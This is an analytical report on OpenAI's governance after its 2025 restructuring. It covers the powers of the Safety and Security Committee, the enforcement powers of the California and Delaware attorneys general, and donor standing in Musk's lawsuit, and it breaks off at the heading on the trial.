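The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. In September 2024, on its recommendation, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board with the power to delay launches, according to Peters, a reporter at The Verge. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair, and Altman and Taylor were no longer on the committee. The Decoder listed the other members as D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

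When OpenAI restructured in 2025, both attorneys general insisted that the committee stay part of the Foundation. Its members therefore act for a charity when they review a model, and an attorney general can hold them to a charity director's duties. OpenAI Group's board can't abolish the committee or replace its members.

Three of the committee's powers come from the California agreement. It oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" of the Foundation and the companies it controls for developing and deploying models. It has "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the applicable risk thresholds.

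The last part of that power matters because OpenAI sets the thresholds itself, in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, into levels and sets the precautions required at each level. The committee can halt a model that has passed every test in the framework. If it could only check whether staff had followed the framework, the company could limit the committee's power by writing lenient thresholds. OpenAI had not added this power to the framework by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The version then in force dated from April 2025, before the restructuring.

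Kolter, the chair, can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives everything that the company regularly gives its directors, plus anything else it gives them about the safety and security of AI. These rights are fairly generous, but Kolter won't learn through them about a problem that managers don't tell the board about. The agreement gives these rights only to the chair, although the three other original members get the same papers because they are directors of OpenAI Group.

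The committee's chair is the only member who has to stay off OpenAI Group's board. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel, and Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026. If nobody has left, it now has five members, three of whom are also directors of the company they oversee.

### The unpublished documents

The agreement summarises the committee's powers but leaves the details to other documents. OpenAI has not published any of the three in this table.

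| Document | What it covers | What the California agreement discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous written consent of the nonprofit's board, 15 September 2024 | The committee's authority | One quoted phrase about overseeing safety and security processes |
| Approval contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Which of the company's actions need the committee's approval | The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring |
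| Support and Services Agreement between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Staff, technology and other help for the Foundation | The company provides reasonable help for free, and the Foundation's board decides disputes |

A unanimous written consent is a decision that all the directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. The approval contract is probably the most important of the three, because it should show what happens when the committee and the company disagree. The agreement doesn't specify whether OpenAI Group must wait for the committee's approval before releasing a model or may release it unless the committee says no. A committee of part-time directors would find the first rule much easier to use, because the company could not release anything while they were still deciding.

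OpenAI must promptly give California's attorney general the approval contract and any material amendments to it. The Foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The state can therefore check details that the public can't see. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the written consent and the part of the contract that defines "safety and security". It said publishing them would easily clarify the scope of the committee's rights.

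### Releasing a model the committee doubts

Suppose a new model passes OpenAI's own tests, but the committee suspects that the tests missed something. The committee and OpenAI Group's directors must then consider only the mission. The committee can ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or halt the release. If the company released the model anyway, it would apparently breach the approval contract, and the Foundation could replace the directors responsible.

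The committee's power is less certain before a release. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the only drastic step the agreement names is halting a release. A model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 security incident. The committee could argue that pausing a training run is another safeguard. The company might reply that a pause goes further than halting a release and so exceeds the committee's power. The committee has the better argument, since oversight of development would mean little if it couldn't stop anything, but the agreement's wording leaves the question open.

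When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, it said company leaders would brief members on safety evaluations for "major model releases", Peters reported. A series of minor updates could change how a chatbot treats its users without any one of them counting as major, so members might not be briefed on them.

### Setting prices and selling advertising

The balancing duty governs what OpenAI Group charges for ChatGPT and whether it sells advertising. Its directors may therefore choose the more profitable option.

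But a commercial decision can raise a safety issue. Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview Fortune published in November 2025. He included chatbots' effects on people's mental health, which he said "need to be addressed from a safety standpoint", according to SecurityWeek.

On that view, directors could consider profit when deciding whether to sell advertising, but not when deciding whether ChatGPT should keep a distressed teenager talking longer to show more advertisements. These questions could be harder to separate in practice than in principle, because the same team might settle both in one product plan and the directors might see only the revenue forecast.

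Pricing has less to do with safety, but a very low price might give many more people access to a model with strong hacking abilities. The directors would then have to ignore revenue when deciding whether the model was safe to offer that widely, but could consider it when choosing among safe prices.

### Lobbying on AI law

OpenAI Group's directors can probably consider stockholders' interests when they decide which AI laws to support or oppose, because the clause doesn't mention lobbying. Not for Private Gain criticized this omission in November 2025 because lobbying is one area where commercial interests might conflict with the mission. The committee's quoted authority also concerns how OpenAI develops and deploys models, which doesn't naturally include its relations with legislators.

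However, one could reasonably argue that the clause does cover OpenAI's positions on legislation, because it refers to safety and security "issues", which is broader than decisions about particular models. If a bill required outside testing before every release, OpenAI's position on it could affect the safety of its own models for years. A director who opposed the bill because testing was expensive would be weighing safety against money, which the clause forbids. This argument is stronger the more directly a bill regulates OpenAI's safety practices, and it would be weak for a bill about copyright or taxes.

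If the balancing duty does govern lobbying, then oddly, the directors could consider cost when deciding whether to fight a law that required a safety test, but not when deciding whether to run the same test. If the Foundation thought the company's lobbying was harming the mission, it could respond only by replacing directors.

### Taking a defence contract

A defence contract is the hardest of these cases to classify. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon or had any input into it. By September, the group had found no public answer.

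In context, the word "security" in the clause more likely means the security of OpenAI and its models, such as protection against theft or misuse, than anything involving national security. The passage on Kolter's rights to information supports this, since it refers to the safety and security "of AI" and of AGI. On this reading, the balancing duty governs decisions about doing business with the military, and the directors may take the revenue into account.

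But if the Pentagon wanted contract terms that gave it a model with fewer restrictions, or let it use one where OpenAI couldn't monitor it, the directors would have to decide whether that was safe. They could not accept weaker safeguards to win the contract. The ban on considering "any other interest" would also stop them from weakening safeguards just to please the government, unless they thought good relations with it would serve the mission.

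The most difficult question is whether a harmful use of AI is a safety issue when the model works as intended. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that the OpenAI Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This suggests that a weapon or a surveillance system could conflict with the mission even if it never malfunctioned. But directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests only if they first classify the decision as one about safety or security. If they treat it as a question of which customers to serve, they have to balance the mission against profit.

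The committee might have some influence over this classification, because the clause specifically includes "all actions and decisions" of its members in that role. If the committee formally reviewed a defence contract, it would have a good argument that the mission alone governed the review. The company could still object that the committee had exceeded its authority, and the unpublished documents would matter a great deal in that dispute.

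### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter gave the best public evidence of this in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field also reported this in their trial coverage for The Verge. Kolter said models were delayed many other times because the committee asked questions or wanted more data before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

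Kolter's sworn testimony that the committee had delayed models is meaningful evidence that it does more than approve whatever it receives. A delay can be expensive for a company competing to release the best model. But he didn't identify the models or say when or why the committee delayed them. He has been chair since September 2024, so the delays may predate the safety-and-security clause.

Kolter's word "requested" also leaves unclear whether the committee could force a delay. If the company agreed every time, the committee has never had to test this. Managers might have agreed because they respect the committee's authority, or because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A case where the committee wanted a long delay and the company badly wanted to release the model would show which, but there is no public record of one.

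OpenAI released a powerful model called Astra in September 2026, soon after its security incident. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI didn't respond when TechCrunch asked for his views on its handling of safety since then.

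Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation differently at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether it had staff who worked on AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it didn't. He said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain objected that Taylor's answer left out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. The answer is easier to defend as a reply to the question he was asked, because nobody expects the Foundation to run its own research laboratory. But it was a strange way for its chair to put it. Under the agreements with both states, the company does the safety work and the Foundation checks whether that work is good enough. If the chair thinks of the Foundation mainly as a source of grants, he may give oversight little money or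 attention.

### The worry about part-time directors

The committee's members are part-time directors, some with demanding jobs elsewhere. Not for Private Gain argued in November 2025 that it was "unrealistic" to expect them alone to oversee thousands of employees working on fast-changing technology. It called for full-time staff and expert consultants to make the committee "more than a rubber stamp".

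By September 2026 the group had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support the committee. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. It also had no chief executive. OpenAI could have hired people without announcing it, but this is less likely because it said nothing for a year while critics kept raising the point.

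The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on the people whose work it is supposed to check. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that test models, build safeguards and investigate problems. This partly answers the critics, because the committee doesn't have to test models itself. But these people work for OpenAI Group, whose managers decide how to organise the teams and whether to keep them. One of the teams Kolter listed in May was the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI split it up later in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

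The committee also needs employees to feel free to report problems. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other bodies responsible for safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended their conduct and said that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Theirs is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee may hear less from the people who usually notice risks first.

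The Foundation could address the committee's lack of staff right away. OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, at no charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. The Foundation could use this right to request a team that answers only to the committee. The team would be more independent if the Foundation hired it directly, which it can afford to do with a stake worth close to $200 billion. So the Foundation can't easily blame the company if the committee lacks support.

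OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the complaint about staff directly, but it has taken two relevant steps. One was appointing Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI systems from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk enough, although he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took it. He gives the committee a second expert on AI, and one who is unlikely to be complacent, but as a director he doesn't replace a full-time staff.

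The other step came in November 2026, when OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. The committee could use their findings to check what managers tell it. The findings would be most useful if the researchers could take concerns straight to the committee while it still had time to stop a model's release.

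## What can the attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce?

Both attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for betraying the charity's mission, and both hold written commitments that OpenAI made in October 2025. Neither can sue OpenAI Group merely for favouring profit in its ordinary business, because only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. An attorney general has to work through the Foundation to influence those business decisions.

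### Where the authority comes from

The California Attorney General relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the summary in the office's agreement with OpenAI, the Act makes the office responsible for supervising charitable trusts, enforcing charities' articles of incorporation and protecting their assets. The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, which is how it applies to a Delaware nonprofit. The summary also mentions "public benefit corporations", a term that usually means charitable nonprofits in California law. Delaware uses the same term for the kind of business OpenAI Group is, but the shared name alone doesn't bring OpenAI Group under the Act.

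Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Attorney General Jennings described her duty more modestly in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, as making sure that the charity's original purpose continued and that it had enough money to fulfil it.

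These are general powers, and neither state had a special procedure for approving an AI company's restructuring. Jennings's spokesman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that Delaware usually intervenes at this level over nonprofit hospitals. California has a statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities, but OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that it did not apply to OpenAI. To block the restructuring, the attorneys general would probably have had to persuade a judge, which is why OpenAI sought a promise not to object rather than a licence.

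In the same letter, the lawyers declined to argue about how far Bonta's authority extended, or whether California or Delaware law applied. The agreement partly settles these questions. OpenAI accepted the jurisdiction of the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes under the agreement, which defines the directors' duties by Delaware law, so a California judge would have to apply Delaware law to those duties. OpenAI could still raise its old objections in a lawsuit that didn't depend on the agreement, because each side reserved its rights in other litigation.

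### Reaching the company through the charity

The table gives examples of what an attorney general could act on, and against whom.

| Conduct | Possible defendant | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Foundation sells its stock for too little | The Foundation and its directors | Charity law |
| The Safety and Security Committee lets a dangerous model out for commercial reasons | The Foundation's directors | Charity law |
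| OpenAI Group publishes no annual report on the mission | The Foundation | The commitments to the two states |
| OpenAI Group puts profit first in ordinary business | The Foundation's directors, if they were wrong to leave the company's directors in place | Charity law |
| OpenAI Group deceives customers or endangers the public | OpenAI Group | Laws that apply to any business |

The second and fourth rows follow Not for Private Gain, which wrote in November 2025 that the attorneys general could "in principle" intervene in such cases. Under the fourth row, the Foundation's directors might be at fault for keeping someone on the company's board who had put profit first, even though that person had acted lawfully. An attorney general would need strong evidence to win such a case, probably a long pattern of decisions that hurt the mission, since a single product launch or price rise would prove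 little.

An attorney general can enforce the laws in the last row without making any argument about the mission. California used two of them, unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, in November 2026, when its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, also allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation against a developer that breaks its own published safety framework.

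### A contract and a statement

The California agreement looks much like a contract. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI gave its commitments in return. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit, although he was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, a company in the for-profit business.

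OpenAI might argue that its commitments only describe its plans, because they appear under the heading "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements that something is true, not for promises to do something. The distinction matters because a court can order OpenAI to keep a promise, whereas the attorney general's main complaint about a false representation would be that OpenAI obtained the deal by misleading the office. The argument looks weak, because the line after the heading reads "It is therefore agreed", and most of the paragraphs describe what OpenAI "will" do.

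Unlike the California agreement, Delaware's "Statement of No Objection" is, on its face, one official's decision, and Jennings's office described OpenAI's commitments as a condition for issuing it. The commitments in the two documents are nearly the same. Paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement, on safety and security, repeats paragraph 8 of the California agreement, except that it refers to "the PBC directors" instead of "the PBC Board".

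*Not for Private Gain* compared the Delaware and California documents paragraph by paragraph in September 2026. The first nineteen paragraphs of Delaware's document all have counterparts in California's. They include a requirement to publish an annual report on the mission, which Jennings's office left out of its announcement of the deal. OpenAI would therefore still have to publish that report if it and California ended their agreement.

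Only California obtained a promise to keep both headquarters in the state and a paragraph on the Foundation's charitable assets there. The headquarters promise is subject to the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from leaving if the Foundation's board decided that the mission required a move.

The difference in form matters most if OpenAI breaks a commitment without violating any other law. California could sue on the agreement. Jennings could say that OpenAI no longer met the conditions of her decision, but it is less certain that a court would enforce them as it would a contract. She could still sue the Foundation's directors for breach of their duties without relying on the statement, and a broken written commitment to her office would be useful evidence.

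### Meetings, notice and experts

Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must work out the agenda with the office beforehand and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Delaware has a matching provision, and the office of its attorney general, Jennings, said it would monitor the company every quarter alongside California's.

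These meetings give the two offices regular access to people they might otherwise meet only during an investigation. But OpenAI only has to make its people available, so an attorney general who lost interest could let the meetings lapse without anyone breaking the agreement. As of September 2026, there was no public information about how often the meetings took place or what they covered.

The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

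- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate;
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware receives the same notice for the first three. Under the California agreement, the notice must contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice counts as not filed, so it doesn't start the notice period. A complete notice that arrives after 5 p.m. on a Friday counts from the next business day.

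The attorney general gets advance notice but cannot veto the Foundation's consent. After 21 days, the Foundation may consent unless a court has stopped it. That is short compared with the 384 days Jennings took to review and decide on the restructuring, but it should be long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order, especially if the office already knows the company well from its quarterly meetings.

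The list may have a gap, because it doesn't mention a decision by the Foundation to give up its Class N stock. That would very likely count as a change of control, since other stockholders could then choose the directors, but the agreement doesn't define "change of control".

California can hire experts to review a transaction that requires notice, and the Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. Delaware has a similar right. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jennings used the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and financial analysts from Moelis for the original review. California's right to reimbursement applies only to these transactions, so the state couldn't use it to make the Foundation pay for a machine-learning expert to judge whether the Safety and Security Committee had been too lenient with a new model.

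### What a court could order

The California agreement names a court but sets no fines or other penalties, so the remedies would have to come from general law.

The easiest order to obtain would be one requiring OpenAI to do something specific, such as publish a missing report or give the state a contract it was entitled to see, because a judge can tell whether OpenAI has complied. An order to make better safety decisions would be much harder to write and supervise. In a safety case, an attorney general might do better to ask for steps a court can check, such as full-time staff for the committee or written reasons for each approval.

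As a more drastic remedy, an attorney general who proved a serious breach of duty could ask a court to remove the Foundation directors responsible. The Foundation's new board could then replace OpenAI Group's directors, without the state having to win a case against the company. However, removing two or three people might accomplish little if their colleagues picked similar successors, so the attorney general would probably have to ask the court for some say in who replaced them.

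A court could also protect the Foundation's assets. For example, OpenAI has reportedly suggested that AI companies give the US government 5 percent of their stock. At the $852 billion valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI Group is worth about $43 billion. If the Foundation supplied all of that stock, an attorney general could ask a judge to stop the transfer on the ground that the charity was paying for a gift that also helped the company's other owners.

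Courts have more experience with disputes about money than about technical judgment. When the San Francisco Foundation and its allies asked Bonta to act against OpenAI in April 2025, they cited three California cases. *People v. Orange County Charitable Services* (1999) involved telemarketers who collected donations under false pretences. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a nonprofit had allegedly given its assets to its members for nothing. *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953) concerned an allegedly improper transfer to members when a charity dissolved. OpenAI's lawyers replied that these cases "have no bearing" on its restructuring. Even if the cases do apply to the restructuring, they would offer little help to an attorney general who thought that the Foundation had approved a model too soon.

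The coalition also wanted Bonta to distribute OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities, a remedy that OpenAI's lawyers called unjustified. Undoing the restructuring would be similarly extreme, but the California agreement leaves some room for it. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had withheld no material facts and that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had withheld a material fact, the state could argue that the promise no longer applied. Even then, a judge would hesitate to reverse the deal after investors had put in another $122 billion. An order giving the Foundation more stock or stronger powers seems more realistic.

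### Obstacles to enforcement

Some of the commitments are too vague to enforce easily. For example, OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". It could plausibly claim that almost any safety programme, however weak, meets this commitment. The requirement for a majority of independent directors is more specific, but OpenAI Group's own board decides who counts as independent, and a court might intervene only if its decision was absurd.

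The attorneys general also depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. Bonta's office said it was relying "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and representations. This protects the state if the information was false, but only if someone discovers that it was. Not for Private Gain urged both offices not to accept OpenAI's word that it was complying. Both can subpoena documents, and both did so in 2026 (California's complaint; Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer, and the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of responding with little more than public material and redacted messages.

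The public can't easily check the officials' work either. OpenAI gives the government the approval contract, the notices and its answers at meetings, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to publish them. If an attorney general overlooked or tolerated a violation, outsiders might never know.

Even an attorney general who knows of a violation can decide not to sue. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 because it did not see how the suit served California's public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. It also refused to let Musk and Zilis sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk had made Bonta a party to the federal case, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from being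 sued in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). There were good reasons to stay out of a lawsuit brought by a competitor of OpenAI, but an attorney general has the same discretion to do nothing for worse reasons.

California has its own interest in OpenAI's success. The agreement opens with praise for the company's contribution to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. These benefits are irrelevant to whether a charity is serving humanity. An attorney general who had just negotiated to keep OpenAI in California might be reluctant to antagonise it, although the state's lawsuit a year later suggests that any such reluctance was limited.

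### Was it a good settlement?

Both attorneys general presented the settlement as a success. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that the measures were sufficient to put safety and security first, and that she would "file a lawsuit if I have to". She particularly valued having two independent directors who could judge the company's safety. The terms her office announced are slightly weaker, since only one of the two, the chair, has to be on the Safety and Security Committee.

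OpenAI's Bret Taylor said the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Both claims are true, but he did not mention that the nonprofit had given up direct control and the profits above the caps.

Not for Private Gain called the settlement a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business. But it still described the restructuring as "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission, because OpenAI had given up protections without gaining anything that advanced its purpose.

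The group was less certain whether the attorneys general had more power than before. They have less legal power, because the charity they supervise no longer manages the business. In practice they might do more, because they now have specific commitments to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them. That seems right, and it means that much depends on how actively the officials enforce those commitments. Before the restructuring, the board's duty to the mission covered every business decision, even if an attorney general took no interest in OpenAI.

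Public Citizen rejected the settlement more completely. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent before the deal closed, argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever its legal documents said. After the settlement, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the interests of its company.

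Kolter's later testimony about delayed models is some evidence against this view. But if the directors do refuse to use their powers, an attorney general has a reason to sue them, because the Foundation holds those powers for the public's benefit.

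## Can anyone else enforce the mission in court?

Apart from the attorneys general, the Foundation's own directors are best placed to sue over the mission. Members of the public almost certainly can't, although the mission is supposed to benefit them. Donors may be able to, but Elon Musk, who took OpenAI to trial as a donor, lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had violated its mission. Injured users and consumer-protection agencies can sue OpenAI without relying on the mission.

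### Who may sue for a charity

California's Supreme Court stated the basic rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which OpenAI (2025) quoted in a motion to end Musk's lawsuit. To object to how a charity uses its property, a person must have "some definite interest in the property", as a trustee, a beneficiary or someone entitled to get the property back. Someone who benefits from OpenAI's mission only as a member of the public has no such interest.

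Several sections of California's Corporations Code list who may bring particular claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in federal court in Oakland, applied the first two of these to OpenAI even though the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

| Claim | Who may sue, besides the attorney general |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust (section 5142) | The charity; a member, officer or director; someone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets |
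| Self-dealing by a director (section 5233) | The charity; a member, officer or director; someone the attorney general has authorised |
| Removal of a director (section 5223) | A director; a large enough group of members |

These lists cover fewer people at OpenAI than they appear to, because under the 2017 bylaws the directors were the only members. But a single director can sue without the others' agreement. In *Holt*, the court let a group of outvoted trustees sue to stop their college from changing what it taught. A Foundation director who thought the board was abandoning the mission would be in much the same position.

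Directors can lose this right when they leave the board. Musk and Shivon Zilis, both former members of the nonprofit, accused its leaders of self-dealing. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim because past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). A board that forced out a director who criticized it could therefore also remove a potential plaintiff.

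Courts sometimes let a person with a "special interest" in a charity sue, usually someone from a small group that the charity serves. OpenAI argued that this exception requires a definite interest in the charity's property. A university promised a grant by the Foundation might be able to sue for the money, but it would struggle to get a court to review a model release. OpenAI Group's larger stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, but that duty doesn't put the mission first.

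### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on 5 August. He and his AI company xAI eventually made 26 claims, including racketeering, false advertising and antitrust violations.

Musk's central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given OpenAI money on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that Altman and Brockman had then moved its staff and technology into a business that enriched insiders. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one should in fairness give up. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $13 billion.

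In November 2024 Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued. She refused in March 2025 because she considered it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a trust. She wrote that if they had, an injunction would be in the public interest, and using the public's money to fund a conversion would cause "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an early trial on the trust claim. OpenAI had told her that Musk had just offered about $97.4 billion for its assets, and she thought this weakened his argument that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

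Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of the other claims over the following months but let the fraud claims continue, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft*. Musk dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and the claim against Microsoft.

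### Can a donor enforce a gift?

Traditionally, a donor has no more right than anyone else to enforce a charity's purpose after making a gift. The Third Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by American scholars and judges, instead allows a settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, to sue to enforce it. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Musk could sue as a settlor, citing "the modern trend in that direction". OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the Restatement's rule and that a federal judge should not anticipate a change in state law.

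OpenAI also argued that Musk wasn't legally the donor. He contributed about $38 million, more than a quarter of the $133.2 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. But he gave the money through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and through YC, a sponsor that could accept tax-deductible gifts for OpenAI. A donor-advised fund owns the money it receives. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money goes. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue such a fund for mismanaging his contributions. OpenAI argued that Musk's case was even weaker because he was suing a charity that the funds had later donated to.

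Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. She wrote that accepting it would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Her reasoning makes practical sense because many large donors give through intermediaries for tax reasons, and few expect to lose any say over what the charity promised. But this was one trial judge's ruling on California law, and other courts don't have to follow it.

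### Did the money come with conditions?

OpenAI's main defence was that Musk's donations carried no enforceable conditions. Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charitable corporation creates a trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose, not for the charity's work in general. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted donations. OpenAI said the conditions that Musk's lawyers named were the same commitments it had made to everyone in its certificate of incorporation and the OpenAI Charter. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued at the trial that the money came without conditions, so Musk did "not have a charitable trust to enforce", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

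Oddly, under this defence, a donor who wanted OpenAI to do exactly what its mission said would have no right to enforce it, while a donor who attached a narrow condition of their own might. But OpenAI would still have to use donations for its mission. To support the defence, it cited *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), which says that a charitable corporation's stated purposes bind all its assets. OpenAI's position therefore implied that the mission was binding, even though Musk couldn't enforce it.

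Musk had no written gift agreement, so he relied mostly on emails and text messages. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that if they were "doing b-corp" three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie".

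Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" in March 2025 but did not think they settled the matter. Other evidence implied that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. The September 2017 email can also be read for or against Musk, because he was still asking for a firm commitment and so may not have had one. His direct donations stopped that year, so he had probably given most of the money before he made the demand.

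The open-source condition was weaker still, because the 2015 certificate committed OpenAI only to seek to open-source the technology "when applicable". OpenAI amended this in April 2020 to say it would seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit. She compared the donor to a parent who can't decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The comparison understates a charity's obligations, since a charity, unlike a grown child, has a legal purpose, but it fairly describes how little a donor can usually do to enforce them.

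### The remedies Musk wanted

Although Musk said he was defending a charity, in January 2026 he said he wanted more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would pay to him personally. His expert, Paul Wazzan, started with the value of the business, worked out the nonprofit's share and then estimated how much of that share came from Musk's contributions.

On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. The money would now go to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to:

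- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers;
- undo the October 2025 restructuring;
- order OpenAI to honour its original commitments, with the judge supervising future products, fundraising and transactions.

OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk was now trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, which Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled he couldn't do. It argued that permanent supervision by a federal court would displace the two attorneys general, who had spent over a year reviewing the deal. It also pointed out that Musk had not tried to stop the restructuring before it closed. Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, "not this [2025] transaction itself".

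Some of this was a complaint about late notice, but the objection about standing could affect any donor. Donors who ask for money for themselves are taking it from the charity, and those who ask for it on the charity's behalf may have no right to sue. Asking only for an order that the charity use the gift as promised would be safer, but that might achieve little once the charity has spent the money.

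When the case went to trial, OpenAI and Microsoft risked having to return as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, Michigan Public reported.

### The trial and the verdict

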